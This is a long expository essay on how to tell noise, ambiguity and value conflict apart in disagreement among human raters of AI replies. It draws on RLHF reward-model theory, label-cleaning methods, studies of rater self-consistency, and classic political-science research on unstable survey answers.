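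| | List | Rejection | Evasive reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to 60% of raters | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Value to 30% of raters | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Value to 10% of raters | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average value | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Average share of votes won | 60% | 65% | 25% |

The list has the highest average value, and a majority prefers it to each of the other replies. But the reward model gives the rejection the highest score, because raters so often prefer the rejection to the evasive reply. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that the Borda count can fail to select an option that beats every other option head-to-head. If the developer had left out the evasive reply, the list would have won by 60% to 40%. The ranking of two replies can therefore depend on which other replies the raters saw.

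Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count can also give raters a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60% who favour the list all claimed to prefer the evasive reply to the rejection, the rejection's share would fall to 35% and the list would come first. These false votes would not fit the split into noise, ambiguity and value conflict, because they would not be slips, misreadings or honest statements of value.

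Pooling does much better when the hidden context acts as independent noise. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the model ranks replies by their average value if the hidden context adds an independent random amount to the value of each reply, drawn from the same distribution every time (with a mild condition on its shape). The votes in the table don't fit this assumption. The list beats the rejection, so under noise of this kind it should do at least as well against the evasive reply as the rejection does. But the list wins only 60% of those votes, while the rejection wins 90%. Pooled votes can therefore sometimes refute a noise explanation, but they can't show whether different readings or different values explain the variation instead.

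Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Suppose half the raters value the rejection 3 points more than the list and the other half value it 1 point less. The rejection is better by 1 point on average. If instead half value it 1 point more and half value it 3 points less, it is worse by 1 point on average. Both populations split their votes evenly, so any method has to give the same answer for both and will be wrong about at least one of them.

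"Distributional Preference Learning: Understanding and Accounting for Hidden Context in RLHF" proposes that a reward model give each reply a range of possible scores. A wide range is a sign of hidden context, meaning variables that affect the ratings but are missing from the data. The width measures how much those variables matter but does not identify them, so a reply that confuses raters and one that divides them by values can have equally wide ranges.

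The Borda theorem describes an idealised model with unlimited data, equal numbers of comparisons for every pair and complete freedom to give each reply its own score. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* also cites a concern from Dai and Fleisig that elections have a fixed list of candidates, whereas a chatbot can produce a vast range of related replies and changes as developers collect more data. These differences make it hard to predict exactly how a real reward model will rank replies, but they don't provide any way to identify what caused a split vote.

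### Using known groups to find spam

Statistical models can better separate the causes of disagreement when the data include who cast each vote. NUTMEG, a method by Ivey and colleagues, uses information about each rater's background to distinguish careless labels from systematic disagreement. In simulations, it recovered minority opinions.

The method separates spamming from differences between groups by assuming that careful members of the same group never disagree. It looks for the group labels and individual spamming rates that best explain the whole dataset, and it allows each rater to have their own habits when spamming, such as favoring the middle of the scale.

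Ivey and colleagues acknowledge that real data probably contain more variation within groups, and this variation can cause an individual rater to be badly misjudged. In a task with two labels, a rater who guesses at random will still match her group half the time. A careful rater who sincerely disagrees with her group on a quarter of the items, equally often in each direction, therefore looks much like a rater who guesses at random on half of them.

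The assumption can also fail the other way. Suppose that most of the older raters work on a screen that cuts off the end of long comments. Their mistakes would correlate with age, and the model would classify them as the sincere view of older people. Even when the assumption holds, NUTMEG separates only spam from the rest. It does not distinguish groups whose correct labels differ because they read an item differently from groups whose labels differ because they hold different values.

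Ivey and colleagues tested NUTMEG on real ratings of politeness and offensiveness, grouping raters by gender, age, race and education. They trained models to predict how the members of each group would label new items. For politeness, cleaning the labels with NUTMEG gave better predictions than the other methods they tried, including training on all the raw labels. For offensiveness, it made no significant difference. They suspect that disagreement about offensiveness in this dataset does not follow these groups. For instance, some raters object to vulgar language even in an encouraging remark.

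Small groups are a further problem because they require more labels per item. In the simulations, NUTMEG reached 92% accuracy with five labels per item for a group making up 30% of the raters, but it would have needed more than fifteen for a group making up 10%.

### Using response times

Another approach records how long each choice takes. *Time will tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021) starts from the problem that, without an assumption about the shape of the noise, choices alone reveal nothing about preferences, not even which of two options a person prefers. The Bradley-Terry formula hides this problem by assuming that noise is symmetric, which implies that anyone who picks A more than half the time prefers it.

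For example, suppose Dana's view of the two replies fluctuates. The list seems better to her by 1 point in 60% of her choices, and the rejection seems better by 2.75 points in the other 40%. On average she favours the rejection by half a point, but she picks the list 60% of the time. An analyst who assumes symmetric noise will wrongly conclude that she favours the list on average.

Response times can help because people tend to decide faster when the options are further apart. Psychologists have found this when people judge which of two numbers is larger and when they choose between colours. If this applies to Dana, she will choose the list slowly and the rejection quickly, since the rejection seems much better whenever she chooses it. The analyst can tell from this difference in speed that the 60% may be misleading.

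Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), in the working-paper version of *Time Will Tell*, turn this idea into an exact test. Let $p$ be the share of choices that go to A. Let $F_A(t)$ be the share of A choices that take no longer than $t$ seconds, and $F_B(t)$ the same for B. The person must like A at least as much as B if

$$F_B(t) \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,F_A(t) \quad \text{for all } t$$

Multiplying both sides by $1-p$ shows that the condition requires the person to pick B within any time limit no more often than she picks A within it. Since quicker choices come from larger momentary leads, leads for B above any given size are no more common than leads for A above that size. The average lead therefore cannot favour B.

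Dana fails the test because all her quickest choices are for the rejection. The method therefore gives no conclusion, which is better than a wrong one. If she took equally long to choose either option, the test would show that she prefers the list. The test becomes easier to pass as choices become more one-sided, because the factor on the right rises from 1.5 at $p = 0.6$ to 9 at $p = 0.9$.

The test does not show whether Ben is noisier than Ana or cares less. It could if a given lead produced the same response time in both of them, because a noisier Ben would have larger momentary leads in both directions and so would answer faster than a Ben who cared less. But people read and click at different speeds. Once the analyst lets the relationship between leads and response times vary by rater, the two versions of Ben again produce identical data.

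To separate preference from noise, the test assumes that people choose faster when they prefer one option more strongly. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that the test can tolerate additional randomness in timing if it comes from an independent source and does not systematically reverse this pattern. Careless rating may well break the assumption. A bored rater who clicks on the right-hand reply after two seconds will appear to prefer it strongly. If reply A usually appears on the right, the test could show that she prefers A when she would have preferred B had she read both replies.

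Survey researchers can apply the same idea to groups. *Who Likes It More?* (Alos Ferrer and Garagnani, 2025) uses response times to elicit group preferences and to estimate biases in how people respond. But even with response times, researchers who have only one answer from each person still cannot distinguish a group of raters who all waver like Dana from a group split into two firm camps.

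## Asking the same person twice

Asking raters the same question twice can distinguish a group whose members all waver from a group split between two firm, opposing views. A common proposal generalises from this case by measuring noise as raters' disagreement with themselves and treating any remaining disagreement between raters as real.

Asking the same person twice could help developers tell minority opinions from noise. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) cites work by Kapania and colleagues in which practitioners could not tell the two apart.

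### Subtracting the noise

In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) turn the proposal into a method for cleaning labels such as "toxic" and "not toxic". They look for each rater's primary label, the one she would give most often if she judged the same item attentively many times with no memory of her earlier answers. Any other label counts as a flip, whether it comes from a slip, a misunderstanding or a temporary change of mind.

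Suppose there are two possible labels, and each answer is a flip with probability $f$. A rater who answers twice contradicts herself when exactly one of her answers is a flip, so her rate of self-disagreement $r$ gives the flip rate:

$$r = 2f(1-f) \qquad\text{so}\qquad f = \frac{1-\sqrt{1-2r}}{2}$$

Now let $q$ be the share of raters who called a comment toxic. Some of them flipped to "toxic" and others flipped away from it. Undoing both gives $q^*$, the share whose primary label is "toxic":

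$$q^* = \frac{q - f}{1 - 2f}$$

If the result is negative, the method sets it to zero.

In a well-known dataset of toxic comments, Gordon and colleagues estimated an average flip rate of 12.2%, meaning that raters contradict themselves about 21% of the time. Correcting for that rate reduces a 40% minority only to 37% but removes a 12% minority entirely, so plenty of disagreement remains. Gordon and colleagues calculate that even a classifier that always gave the majority's label would score 0.73 on a measure where chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. Ordinary evaluations, which compare classifiers with a single label per comment, had reported scores of up to 0.95.

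Ideally, the method would use several repeat answers from every rater on every item, but Gordon and colleagues say this is rarely feasible. They therefore group items by how much raters disagree with one another, and estimate one flip rate per group from whatever repeats exist. This brings back the original problem, because a group can mix items on which raters firmly disagree with items on which they answer inconsistently. For example, a group might contain equal numbers of two kinds of comment, both of which 40% of raters call toxic. On the first kind, 40% of raters firmly believe the comment is toxic and the rest firmly believe it is not. On the second, every rater leans towards "not toxic" but says "toxic" 40% of the time. Across the group, raters contradict their own earlier answers 24% of the time on average, and the formula estimates that 36% of raters have "toxic" as their primary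 label. The true figures are 40% for the first kind and zero for the second.

For datasets with no repeats, Gordon and colleagues predict each rater's labels from those of similar raters and count failed predictions as flips. They acknowledge that this works poorly when a person's disagreement is stable but doesn't follow any group, which means a rater with unusual values would look noisy.

Even unlimited repeats would not solve the problem of vague weights. The two raters described earlier accepted the same range of trade-off weights but chose values within it differently, so one picked the list 52% of the time and the other 29%. Their primary labels are therefore opposites, and the correction would make two people with the same vague view appear to disagree firmly.

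### Agreement within raters and between them

Abercrombie and colleagues approach the problem by reading agreement within raters alongside agreement between them. Crossing the two gives four cases, which could be filled in as follows:

| | Raters agree with one another | Raters disagree with one another |
|---|---|---|
| Each rater repeats her answer | A clear item, or a shared misreading | Different values, or different fixed readings |
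| Raters change their answers | Everyone changed together, for example after new guidelines | Slips, close calls or vague weights |

The bottom-left case is rare because raters who waver independently will also disagree with one another. In the right-hand column, repeat ratings separate steady from unsteady disagreement, but each cell still contains more than one cause.

Researchers seldom collect the data needed to fill in the table. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, writes that they measure self-agreement far less often than agreement between people, although, as Abercrombie and colleagues argue, measuring it helps separate inconsistency from real variation. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, likewise complain that researchers who collect moral judgements for use in AI systems almost always ask each person only once.

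### Ten sessions of kidney decisions

To measure how much such answers vary, Boerstler and colleagues showed people pairs of fictional patients and asked which should receive the only available kidney. In Study One, the patients differed in decades of life gained, number of child dependents, past drinking and past serious crimes. In Study Two, they differed in years of life gained, elderly dependents, time on the waiting list, expected working hours after the transplant and obesity.

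Each session contained 60 pairs, and participants could complete up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, once in Study One and twice in Study Two. Boerstler and colleagues swapped which side each patient was shown on and shuffled the order of the patients' features to make the repeats harder to notice. They intended three of the six pairs to be uncontroversial and three to be controversial.

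To guard against carelessness, they also discarded any session in which a participant failed an attention check, for example by giving a kidney to someone who would lose years of life from it. They analysed only people who had contributed at least 300 answers, which left 19 of 30 recruits in Study One and 52 of 82 in Study Two.

Stability here means the share of a person's answers to a repeated pair that match her more frequent choice. It can't fall below 50%, and someone who answered by coin toss each of the twenty times a pair was shown would average about 59%. In Study Two, average stability was 99.0% to 99.6% on the uncontroversial pairs and 85.8% to 87.9% on the controversial ones. Individuals ranged from 50% to 100% on the controversial pairs, and only five of the 52 gave the same answer every time to all six pairs. Answers were more stable in Study One, where stability was 89.7% to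 95.3% on the pairs meant to be controversial, but only one of those pairs divided participants as much as intended.

One controversial pair in Study Two shows how repeated questions can help separate noise from disagreement. Across all answers, 52.9% favoured one patient and 47.1% the other, a split that random answering could also produce. But average stability on that pair was 86.4%, far above the 59% expected from random answers, so most of the split must come from people who lean different ways. If we take the remaining 13.6% as the flip rate, Gordon and colleagues' formula changes the split only to 54% against 46%.

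To use the other answers too, Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model to each session of each participant, had it predict a choice for every possible pair of patients, and counted how often two models agreed. In Study Two, models of the same person's sessions agreed 79.6% of the time on average, compared with 73.4% for models of different people. Some of the disagreement arises because 60 answers are too few to pin down a person's rule. To gauge this effect, the researchers simulated a decision-maker who applied a fixed rule perfectly, and found that models fitted to its separate sessions agreed 88.6% of the time. The corresponding figures in Study One were 80.9%, 75.2% and 88.3%.

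Boerstler and colleagues find it surprising that people agreed with themselves only about six points more than with others, but the comparison understates the difference. They fitted each model to all of a person's sessions when comparing different people, and to only one session when comparing a person with themselves. Having less data was enough to lower the fixed rule's result by more than 11 points. The gap between 79.6% and 88.6% is better evidence that the way people decided changed between sessions, though a real person's rule may also be harder to learn than the invented one.

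### Slips, close calls and vague weights

If slips caused the wavering, they should have affected every pair about equally. But people almost never wavered on the uncontroversial pairs, so plain slips can account for about one percentage point of instability, leaving some 11 to 13 points on the controversial pairs unexplained. Study Two also asked participants to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it in fewer than 2% of trials. (The attention checks had already removed some of the most careless answers, so an ordinary rating task may contain more slips.)

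Response times are also evidence against carelessness. Dropping the faster answers did not make the rest more stable. On each controversial pair, people took longer when they departed from their usual choice, whereas hurried clicking would have made those answers faster. On the evenly split pair, for example, departures took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 for usual choices.

Close calls explain this better. On this account, each participant has exact weights and a little noise, which can change the choice when two patients' priority scores are close but not when they are far apart. To test this, Boerstler and colleagues fitted a Bradley-Terry model to each person's choices and used it to estimate the gap between the two scores. On the controversial pairs, people were more stable where their own estimated gap was larger, with a rank correlation of 0.54. Part of this correlation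 may come from the estimation method, because the repeated pairs were among the choices used to estimate the weights. A person who wavered on a pair would therefore tend to receive weights that made it look close.

Vague weights would produce the same pattern. In one of the uncontroversial pairs, the two patients had waited equally long, but one would gain 20 years of life instead of 10, had a dependent, could work 30 hours a week instead of none, and was less obese. No sensible set of weights favours the other patient, so even someone with very vague weights would answer consistently. In a controversial pair, one patient would gain five more years of life and had one more dependent, while the other had waited two years longer and could work 20 more hours a week. If some of the weights a person finds acceptable favour one patient and some favour the other, that person could waver and take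 longer to answer.

Boerstler and colleagues' regression predicts stability of about 86% when the estimated gap is zero, which fits neither account in its simplest form. A noisy person with exact weights should choose almost at random at that point. People with vague weights might be more consistent if they tend to resolve doubt in the same direction. But the regression fits a straight line to a measure that cannot exceed 100%, so its prediction at zero is unreliable. The scores may also miss something that participants cared about, such as a rule that nobody should wait more than five years.

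Boerstler and colleagues say they lack causal evidence for any single explanation. They suggest instability might also come from weak preferences or the participants' surroundings. Their samples were small and mostly American, and the participants had nothing at stake.

Self-disagreement can also follow a pattern that noise would not. Shvets describes an expert who divided three Sumerian myths into segments and assigned each segment one of seven functions, such as "disruption" or "negotiation". The expert, who had also devised the scheme, repeated the task three times per myth, at intervals of five weeks to ten months. The expert's agreement with their own earlier work was 0.47 to 0.73 for segment boundaries but only 0.17 to 0.29 for functions, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

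In two of the myths, the expert tended to begin the same function one step earlier or later than in another reading. Gordon and colleagues assume that a flip lands on another label at random, so an analyst who subtracted these shifts as noise would lose the pattern. The study has only one human reader, and Shvets designed the test for the one-step shift after noticing it in the data. Still, the expert's self-disagreement here seems to carry information about how a person reads.

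### People who vary their answers on purpose

A person might also give different answers knowingly. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2017) asked people to choose between lotteries. In one part of the experiment, they told participants that a question would be repeated, then asked it several times in a row. A large majority still changed their answer at least once. Forgetting can't explain this, and slips are a poor explanation. Some participants also paid a small fee to have their choice made by a coin flip.

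Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed Preferences under Uncertainty*, come closer to the small-improvement test. Their participants chose between a gamble with known odds and one with unknown odds, or left the choice to a random device. Many kept using the device across a range of known odds, which we would expect if their weights were vague but not if they were indifferent. But some people may simply like randomising, perhaps because it feels like spreading their bets.

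These experiments weaken the assumption that a changed answer is an error. They don't show that raters of chatbot replies vary their answers deliberately, since a rater has no lottery prize to hedge. A developer could investigate this by letting raters decline to choose. McElfresh and colleagues (2021) did this for kidney allocation in *Indecision Modeling*, and compared several mathematical accounts of why people decline. In one kind of account, people decline because the options are too close in value, and in another, because each option is much better than the other in some respect. A forced choice hides this difference because the person has to pick a patient either way.

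Boerstler and colleagues note that a participant who is indifferent between patients might choose different ones on different days while following a stable strategy. The choice matters to the patients, so a system trained on those answers needs some way to represent the participant's indifference.

Some developers may remove inconsistent answers. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes options such as excluding raters whose consistency falls below a threshold, giving their ratings less weight, and excluding items on which most raters are inconsistent. It also suggests using inconsistency to find items and instructions that need rewriting. But excluding raters or items can discard useful information. As Boerstler and colleagues point out, difficult cases reveal the most about where a person's judgement tips from one option to the other. In the pet example, if a rater always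 picks the very helpful version of the list, we learn only that her weight on helpfulness exceeds 0.50. Her wavering over the original list would have shown roughly where the weight lies.

### Consistency without repeats

Amidei (2020), in *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity*, proposes a test that needs no repeated questions. It checks whether a rater's votes on three pairs are transitive, meaning they don't form a circle such as A over B, B over C and C over A. The test costs less than asking again. Amidei adds that repeats lengthen the session, so tired raters may lower their standards.

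A rater can easily pass the transitivity test by luck. Three forced choices have eight possible outcomes, six of which are transitive, so a rater who tosses a coin for each choice passes 75% of the time. Amidei therefore considers the measure unsuitable for forced choices. If raters may also declare a tie, 13 of the 27 possible outcomes are transitive, so random answers pass only 48% of the time.

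If the vague rater from the earlier example had to choose, she might pick a new weight for each comparison. Her votes on the list, the slightly improved list and the rejection would then form a circle 19% of the time, little better than the 25% for a coin-tosser. If she instead picked one weight from the same range and used it for the whole session, her votes would never form a circle.

Amidei recognises that a rater asked about "overall quality" may judge one pair of sentences on grammar and another on fluency, and compares the resulting circles (A over B, B over C, C over A) to the ancient puzzle about how many grains make a heap. Such circles can't strictly count as inconsistency by the rater. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) likewise explains that circles arise in human preferences because different attributes dominate different comparisons.

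Whether a filter removes votes that come from vague weights depends on what it checks. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* deletes logically inconsistent labels as errors, but it checks only one pair at a time. It drops a pair if the preferred reply has a lower quality label than the rejected one, for example if the preferred reply is labeled "normal" and the rejected one "good". These contradictions make up less than 0.1% of the samples. A circle of votes across three pairs (A over B, B over C, C over A) would pass, because no single pair in it contradicts itself.

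The filter can still treat a trade-off as an error. For general-domain data, the AI model GPT-4o scored each reply on several dimensions. The researchers averaged the scores and converted them into quality labels of "good", "normal" or "bad", with some manual correction. In the pet example, the list's two scores average 5.5 and the rejection's average 6, but a rater who gives helpfulness a weight of 0.6 would prefer the list. If the cut-off between "normal" and "good" fell between those averages, the filter would delete her vote as illogical, although she had only weighted the dimensions differently.

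*You Only Judge Once* (2026) does remove circles. To build a test of reward models for video, its researchers collected about 94,000 comparisons of replies from 19 AI models, combined the raters' preferences into one graph, and deleted links until no circles were left. The number of links fell from 57,998 to 45,036, a loss of more than a fifth. The paper attributes the circles to disagreements between raters, and such circles don't require anyone to be inconsistent. Suppose three raters rank the pet replies as follows:

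- list, rejection, evasive reply
- rejection, evasive reply, list
- evasive reply, list, rejection

Each rater's ranking is transitive, but two of the three raters prefer the list to the rejection, two prefer the rejection to the evasive reply, and two prefer the evasive reply to the list. Deleting one of these preferences to break the circle would overrule a majority, and the circle could come from a conflict of values. Deletion would also remove circles caused by vague weights.

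A developer can instead model the circles rather than treat them all as errors. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) adds a component for cyclic preferences to the usual single score, and reports that the combined model consistently outperforms a Bradley-Terry model. The combined model doesn't show whether a given circle came from one rater's vague weights or from several raters' different values.

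### What a steady answer can hide

A rater who always misreads a prompt, or who has the rating scale upside down, could pass a repeat test perfectly, and a method that treats stable answers as firmly held views would misclassify the mistake as one. Swapping the sides on which the replies appear, as Boerstler and colleagues did with the patients in their study, exposes a rater who always clicks on the right, but not one who always picks the longer reply without reading either. High consistency is therefore good evidence against random error but weak evidence about values.

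Memory can make random answers look consistent. Suppose a rater answers by tossing a coin, except that on half of the repeats she remembers her first answer and gives it again. She will contradict herself 25% of the time instead of 50%. Gordon and colleagues' formula would then give a flip rate of about 15%, and she would look like someone with a definite view who occasionally slips. The formula assumes that the two answers are independent, but a rater who wants to appear reliable has a reason to repeat her first answer.

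Waiting longer between repeats weakens this effect, which is why Shvets left at least five weeks between readings. But a longer wait also gives people time to change their minds. If a rater adopts a dog and now favours the rejection, both of her answers may be sincere and carefully considered, but the test would count the difference as noise.

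## Rival explanations of unstable answers in surveys and audits

Since at least the 1940s, political scientists have asked the same people the same questions months or years apart. Many people change their answers, and researchers have offered three main explanations. People may have no view and guess, they may have a firm view that a vague question fails to capture, or they may hold conflicting considerations and answer based on whichever comes to mind. These explanations resemble noise, ambiguity and value conflict within a single person.

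### People who have no view

In 1964, Philip Converse published an analysis of interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical policy question, only about 65% of people chose the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 50% expected if they had answered by tossing a coin. Their 1956 answers were also as accurate as their 1958 answers at predicting their 1960 answers. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the 1958 answers should have been more accurate.

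Converse proposed that some of the public hold a firm view and never change it, while the rest answer at random. If 30% of people held firm views and 70% guessed, thirteen in twenty would give the same answer twice, because half of the guessers would repeat their answer by luck.

The model also predicts answers in the third interview. Out of 100 people, 35 should switch sides between the first two interviews. All of them must be guessers, so their second answers should not predict their third. The other 65 are 30 people with firm views and 35 guessers who gave the same answer twice by chance, so about 73% of the 65 should repeat their answer in the third interview.

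Converse ran this test on the question of whether the government should leave things like electric power and housing to private business. The model predicted that second and third answers would correlate at 0 among people who had switched sides and at 0.47 among those who had not. The actual correlations were 0.004 and 0.49. The model fitted other questions less well, and Converse suggested that a few people had sincerely changed their minds on those.

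Converse called the random answers non-attitudes, a term researchers have since applied to feedback on AI systems. These answers count as noise under the definition used here, but averaging doesn't help with them as it does with slips, because a guesser has no choice in mind and her answers only average out at 50%.

Even the close fit to the data leaves another explanation open. Converse noted that people who understood the question well but felt exactly torn would give the same answers as people who guessed. He thought this explanation of his data was "patently absurd", since it would require some people to be certain and everyone else to be perfectly balanced, with nobody leaning 60% or 70% one way. His judgement that this is implausible is reasonable, but the answers alone do not establish it.

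Converse also said that if an interviewer made the question slightly easier or harder to agree with, a torn person would begin to lean one way, whereas a guesser would go on guessing. The rater with a vague trade-off weight in the earlier example would count as torn on this test, because she chose the list more often as it became more helpful. Converse assumed that his random respondents would have remained random, but he didn't reword the question to check.

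### Firm views and vague questions

Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from the same study. In his model, a person's recorded answer $x$ at interview $t$ is the sum of a true opinion $p$ and an error $u$, which he attributed to vagueness in the question and the response options:

$$x_t = p_t + u_t$$

In the simplest case, nobody's true opinion changes, and the errors are independent of the opinions and of one another. If the errors are also equally large on average at every interview, the correlation between two interviews is

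$$r = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{\mathrm{Var}(p) + \mathrm{Var}(u)}$$

where Var stands for variance, a measure of spread. If true opinions have a variance of 1 and the errors have a variance of 1.5, the correlation is only 0.4, although every opinion is perfectly stable.

With three interviews, an analyst can allow for some real change as well. Real changes of mind accumulate, so they should make answers four years apart less alike than answers two years apart, whereas independent errors should not. Converse had found that answers from the first interview predicted those from the third as well as answers from the second did, so under a model of this kind, little of the instability is real change. Achen concluded that nearly all the inconsistency came from vague questions.

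Achen acknowledged that the data probably violated some of his assumptions. For instance, someone who strongly agrees with a statement can only err towards the middle of the scale, so the errors are not independent of the opinions. He reduced the response categories to three, which should have made this problem worse, and got almost identical results. He also found only slight differences in how well people understood the questions. This is evidence against Converse, who would expect far more error from guessers than from people with firm views.

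The model's weakness is that $u$ includes everything that doesn't last from one interview to the next. Misreading a vague question, clicking the wrong box, guessing and being torn between two values can all add to it. The model can estimate the size of this total, but Achen's claim that it came from the questions was his own interpretation.

### Answering from what comes to mind

Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, rejected an assumption that Converse and Achen had shared, which is that a person with a view on an issue has one fixed view. Their own model has three parts:

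1. Most people hold opposing considerations on most issues. A consideration is a reason for favouring one side, such as the thought of waste at the Pentagon when the question is about defence spending.
2. People answer by averaging the considerations that are on their mind at that moment.
3. Chance partly determines which considerations come to mind, but recent thoughts have an advantage.

Suppose that 80% of a person's considerations favour the liberal side of an issue. If she answers from a single consideration each time, she will give the liberal answer 80% of the time, and two of her answers will match 68% of the time. If she draws three considerations and goes with the majority, she will give the liberal answer about 90% of the time, and two answers will match 81% of the time. The model therefore predicts that people who have thought more about an issue will give steadier answers, even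 if their considerations conflict just as much.

The model also explains why earlier questions can change later answers. In a Cold War experiment that Zaller and Feldman describe, 37% of Americans were willing to allow communist reporters into the United States. The figure was 73% among people who had first answered a question about letting American reporters into Russia. The earlier question would not have affected people answering at random, but it could easily have made people think about fairness. In *Decomposing Public Opinion*, Lauderdale, Hanretty and Vivyan (2018) note a rival argument that many such effects occur because people learn something from the earlier material.

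Zaller and Feldman looked at the considerations directly, using a 1987 survey in which 457 people were interviewed in May and 360 of them again in June. The questions covered job guarantees, aid to black Americans, and government services. Half of the participants answered each question and then said what had gone through their minds. The other half had to talk about the ideas in the question before answering it. Depending on the issue, between 36% and 48% of the first group showed some sign of ambivalence, compared with roughly 75% of the second.

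One participant, a teacher, strongly favoured more government spending in May because of a crisis in education. In June the teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and didn't mention schools. Another participant, when asked about job guarantees, mentioned both the work ethic and the duty to help the needy. She made similar points a month later, but her answer changed from conservative to liberal.

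People whose remarks all pointed the same way gave steadier answers. On job guarantees, when people talked after answering, 91% of those who made only liberal or only conservative remarks chose the same side both times, compared with 50% of those whose remarks were evenly balanced, although there were only seven people in the balanced group. When people talked before answering, the figures were 88% and 63%.

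Part of this relationship may be a product of the method. People who explain an answer they have just given are likely to justify it. Someone who switched sides would then give opposite reasons in the two interviews and so appear to hold conflicting considerations. Remarks that people made before answering are less open to this objection, but they predicted stability less well. Zaller and Feldman attribute the weaker result to errors in coding the remarks. They also found that conflicting considerations within a single interview barely predicted who would later change sides, so one interview mostly failed to reveal the ambivalence linked to switching.

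One of their predictions failed. They expected people to answer more consistently if they had to think first, because more considerations would come to mind. Instead, among the less politically aware, the correlation between the May and June answers on job guarantees was 0.45 for people who had to think first and 0.68 for those asked the ordinary question. The comparison was unfair because only the ordinary question explicitly let people say they had no interest in the issue. About 38% of the less aware gave no opinion in the ordinary version, compared with 4% in the other. This fits Converse's explanation fairly well, since people with no view may have chosen to give no opinion when offered the option.

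Zaller later wrote that the sampling model was still sound but that his subsequent book had overstated the importance of the kind of opinion the model explains. He thought the book had neglected opinions that political leaders cannot easily shape and citizens may be unable to express in a survey.

The teacher's case also shows why the third explanation doesn't exactly match value conflict. The teacher took "government services" to mean schools in May and the size of government in June, which is ambiguity under the definitions used here. But the teacher apparently cared about both schools and limiting government, which is a conflict of values. Zaller and Feldman suspected that changes in how people interpret a question cause more instability than changes in what they remember. The participant who raised the work ethic and the needy both times is a clearer example of value conflict, because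 her reading of the question seems to have stayed the same.

### Attempts to settle the dispute

Each explanation implies a different way to make people's answers steadier.

| Explanation | What the person has | What should steady the answers | Nearest category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Converse | No view | Letting people decline, or helping them form a view | Noise |
| Achen | One stable view | A clearer question | Ambiguity |
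| Zaller and Feldman | Conflicting considerations | Bringing more of them to mind | Value conflict |

Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2019), in *The Importance of Knowing "What Goes with What"*, call the difficulty an "observational equivalence problem", because random error in measuring an opinion looks the same as randomness in the opinion itself. Researchers had tried to address it by comparing people who know a lot about politics with people who know little. If vague questions cause the instability, both groups' answers should be about equally unstable. Some studies found little difference between the groups, and others found a moderate one.

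Freeder and colleagues looked at a more specific kind of knowledge, whether people knew where the parties or candidates stood on the issue. In one American panel, they combined four economic questions into a single scale, which reduces random error, and compared people's scores in 1972 and 1976. The two scores correlated at 0.88 among people who had placed the presidential candidates correctly on all four issues, and at 0.36 among those who had placed them correctly on none. Freeder and colleagues concluded that most of the instability was in the opinions themselves.

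This result makes it unlikely that the questions were equally vague to everyone. But a question about "government services" may be clear to someone who follows party politics and vague to someone who doesn't. Converse had made a related point when he argued that reliability is not a property of the question alone. When vagueness depends on the reader, it is difficult to tell a respondent who finds the question vague from one who has no view. Freeder and colleagues also point out that averaging several questions reduces random variation from any source, so the improvement in stability doesn't show which source was responsible.

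Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, ran experiments to test the effect of clearer questions. They usually repeated a question within the same survey, with other questions in between, so people had almost no time to change their minds. Across 53 surveys, an average of 23% of people gave a different answer the second time. This is close to the 21% that Gordon and colleagues' estimates imply for people who label toxic comments.

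Jenke and King then compared the original wordings of four questions from an American election survey with improved ones. The improvements included labelling the response options and splitting a question that asked two things at once. Instability rose slightly for two of the questions and fell slightly for the other two, and none of the changes was statistically significant. They attribute much of the instability to "intrinsic human stochasticity", meaning randomness in how people decide, and reject both bad questions and a lack of preferences as the main cause.

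The experiments are good evidence that rewriting a reasonably clear question won't remove most of the instability, but weaker evidence about what the remaining randomness is. Many of the surveys asked people to choose between two options, each described by a list of attributes, so people had to trade attributes off against each other. People with vague trade-off weights would also give unstable answers, without making any mistake.

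### Does information narrow the spread?

Michael Alvarez and John Brehm tried to distinguish a lack of information from a conflict of values by looking at how the spread of answers varies. If people are uncertain about a policy, those with more information should give less variable answers, but if their values conflict, more information should not reduce the variation. Someone who believes both that women have a right to decide about their own bodies and that life begins at conception may know all the relevant facts about abortion and still be torn.

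Their statistical model is called a heteroskedastic probit, because it allows the amount of random variation to differ between people. In a simplified form, it is

$$P(\text{support}) = \Phi\left(\frac{v}{\sigma}\right) \qquad\text{with}\qquad \sigma = e^{aC + bI}$$

Here $v$ is how strongly a person's beliefs favour the policy, and $\Phi$ is an S-shaped curve that turns the ratio into a probability, much as the logistic function does in the Bradley-Terry model. The spread $\sigma$ depends on how much the person's values conflict ($C$) and how well informed they are ($I$). If people are uncertain, $b$ should be negative, because information narrows the spread. If their values conflict, $a$ should be positive and $b$ close to zero.

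In *When Core Beliefs Collide* (1993), Alvarez and Brehm applied the method to attitudes towards abortion in a large American survey from 1988 and reported that the results supported their theory of conflicting beliefs. The published article, *American Ambivalence Towards Abortion Policy* (1995), again concluded that conflicting core beliefs make people ambivalent about abortion.

They got a different result in *Are Americans Ambivalent Towards Racial Policies?* (1997), which examined four policy choices and six beliefs that might affect them, including individualism, authoritarianism and anti-black stereotyping. They concluded that people's answers varied because of uncertainty rather than ambivalence. A measure of "modern racism", which covers resentment of black Americans' demands more than open claims of inferiority, explained the policy choices better than the rival beliefs did.

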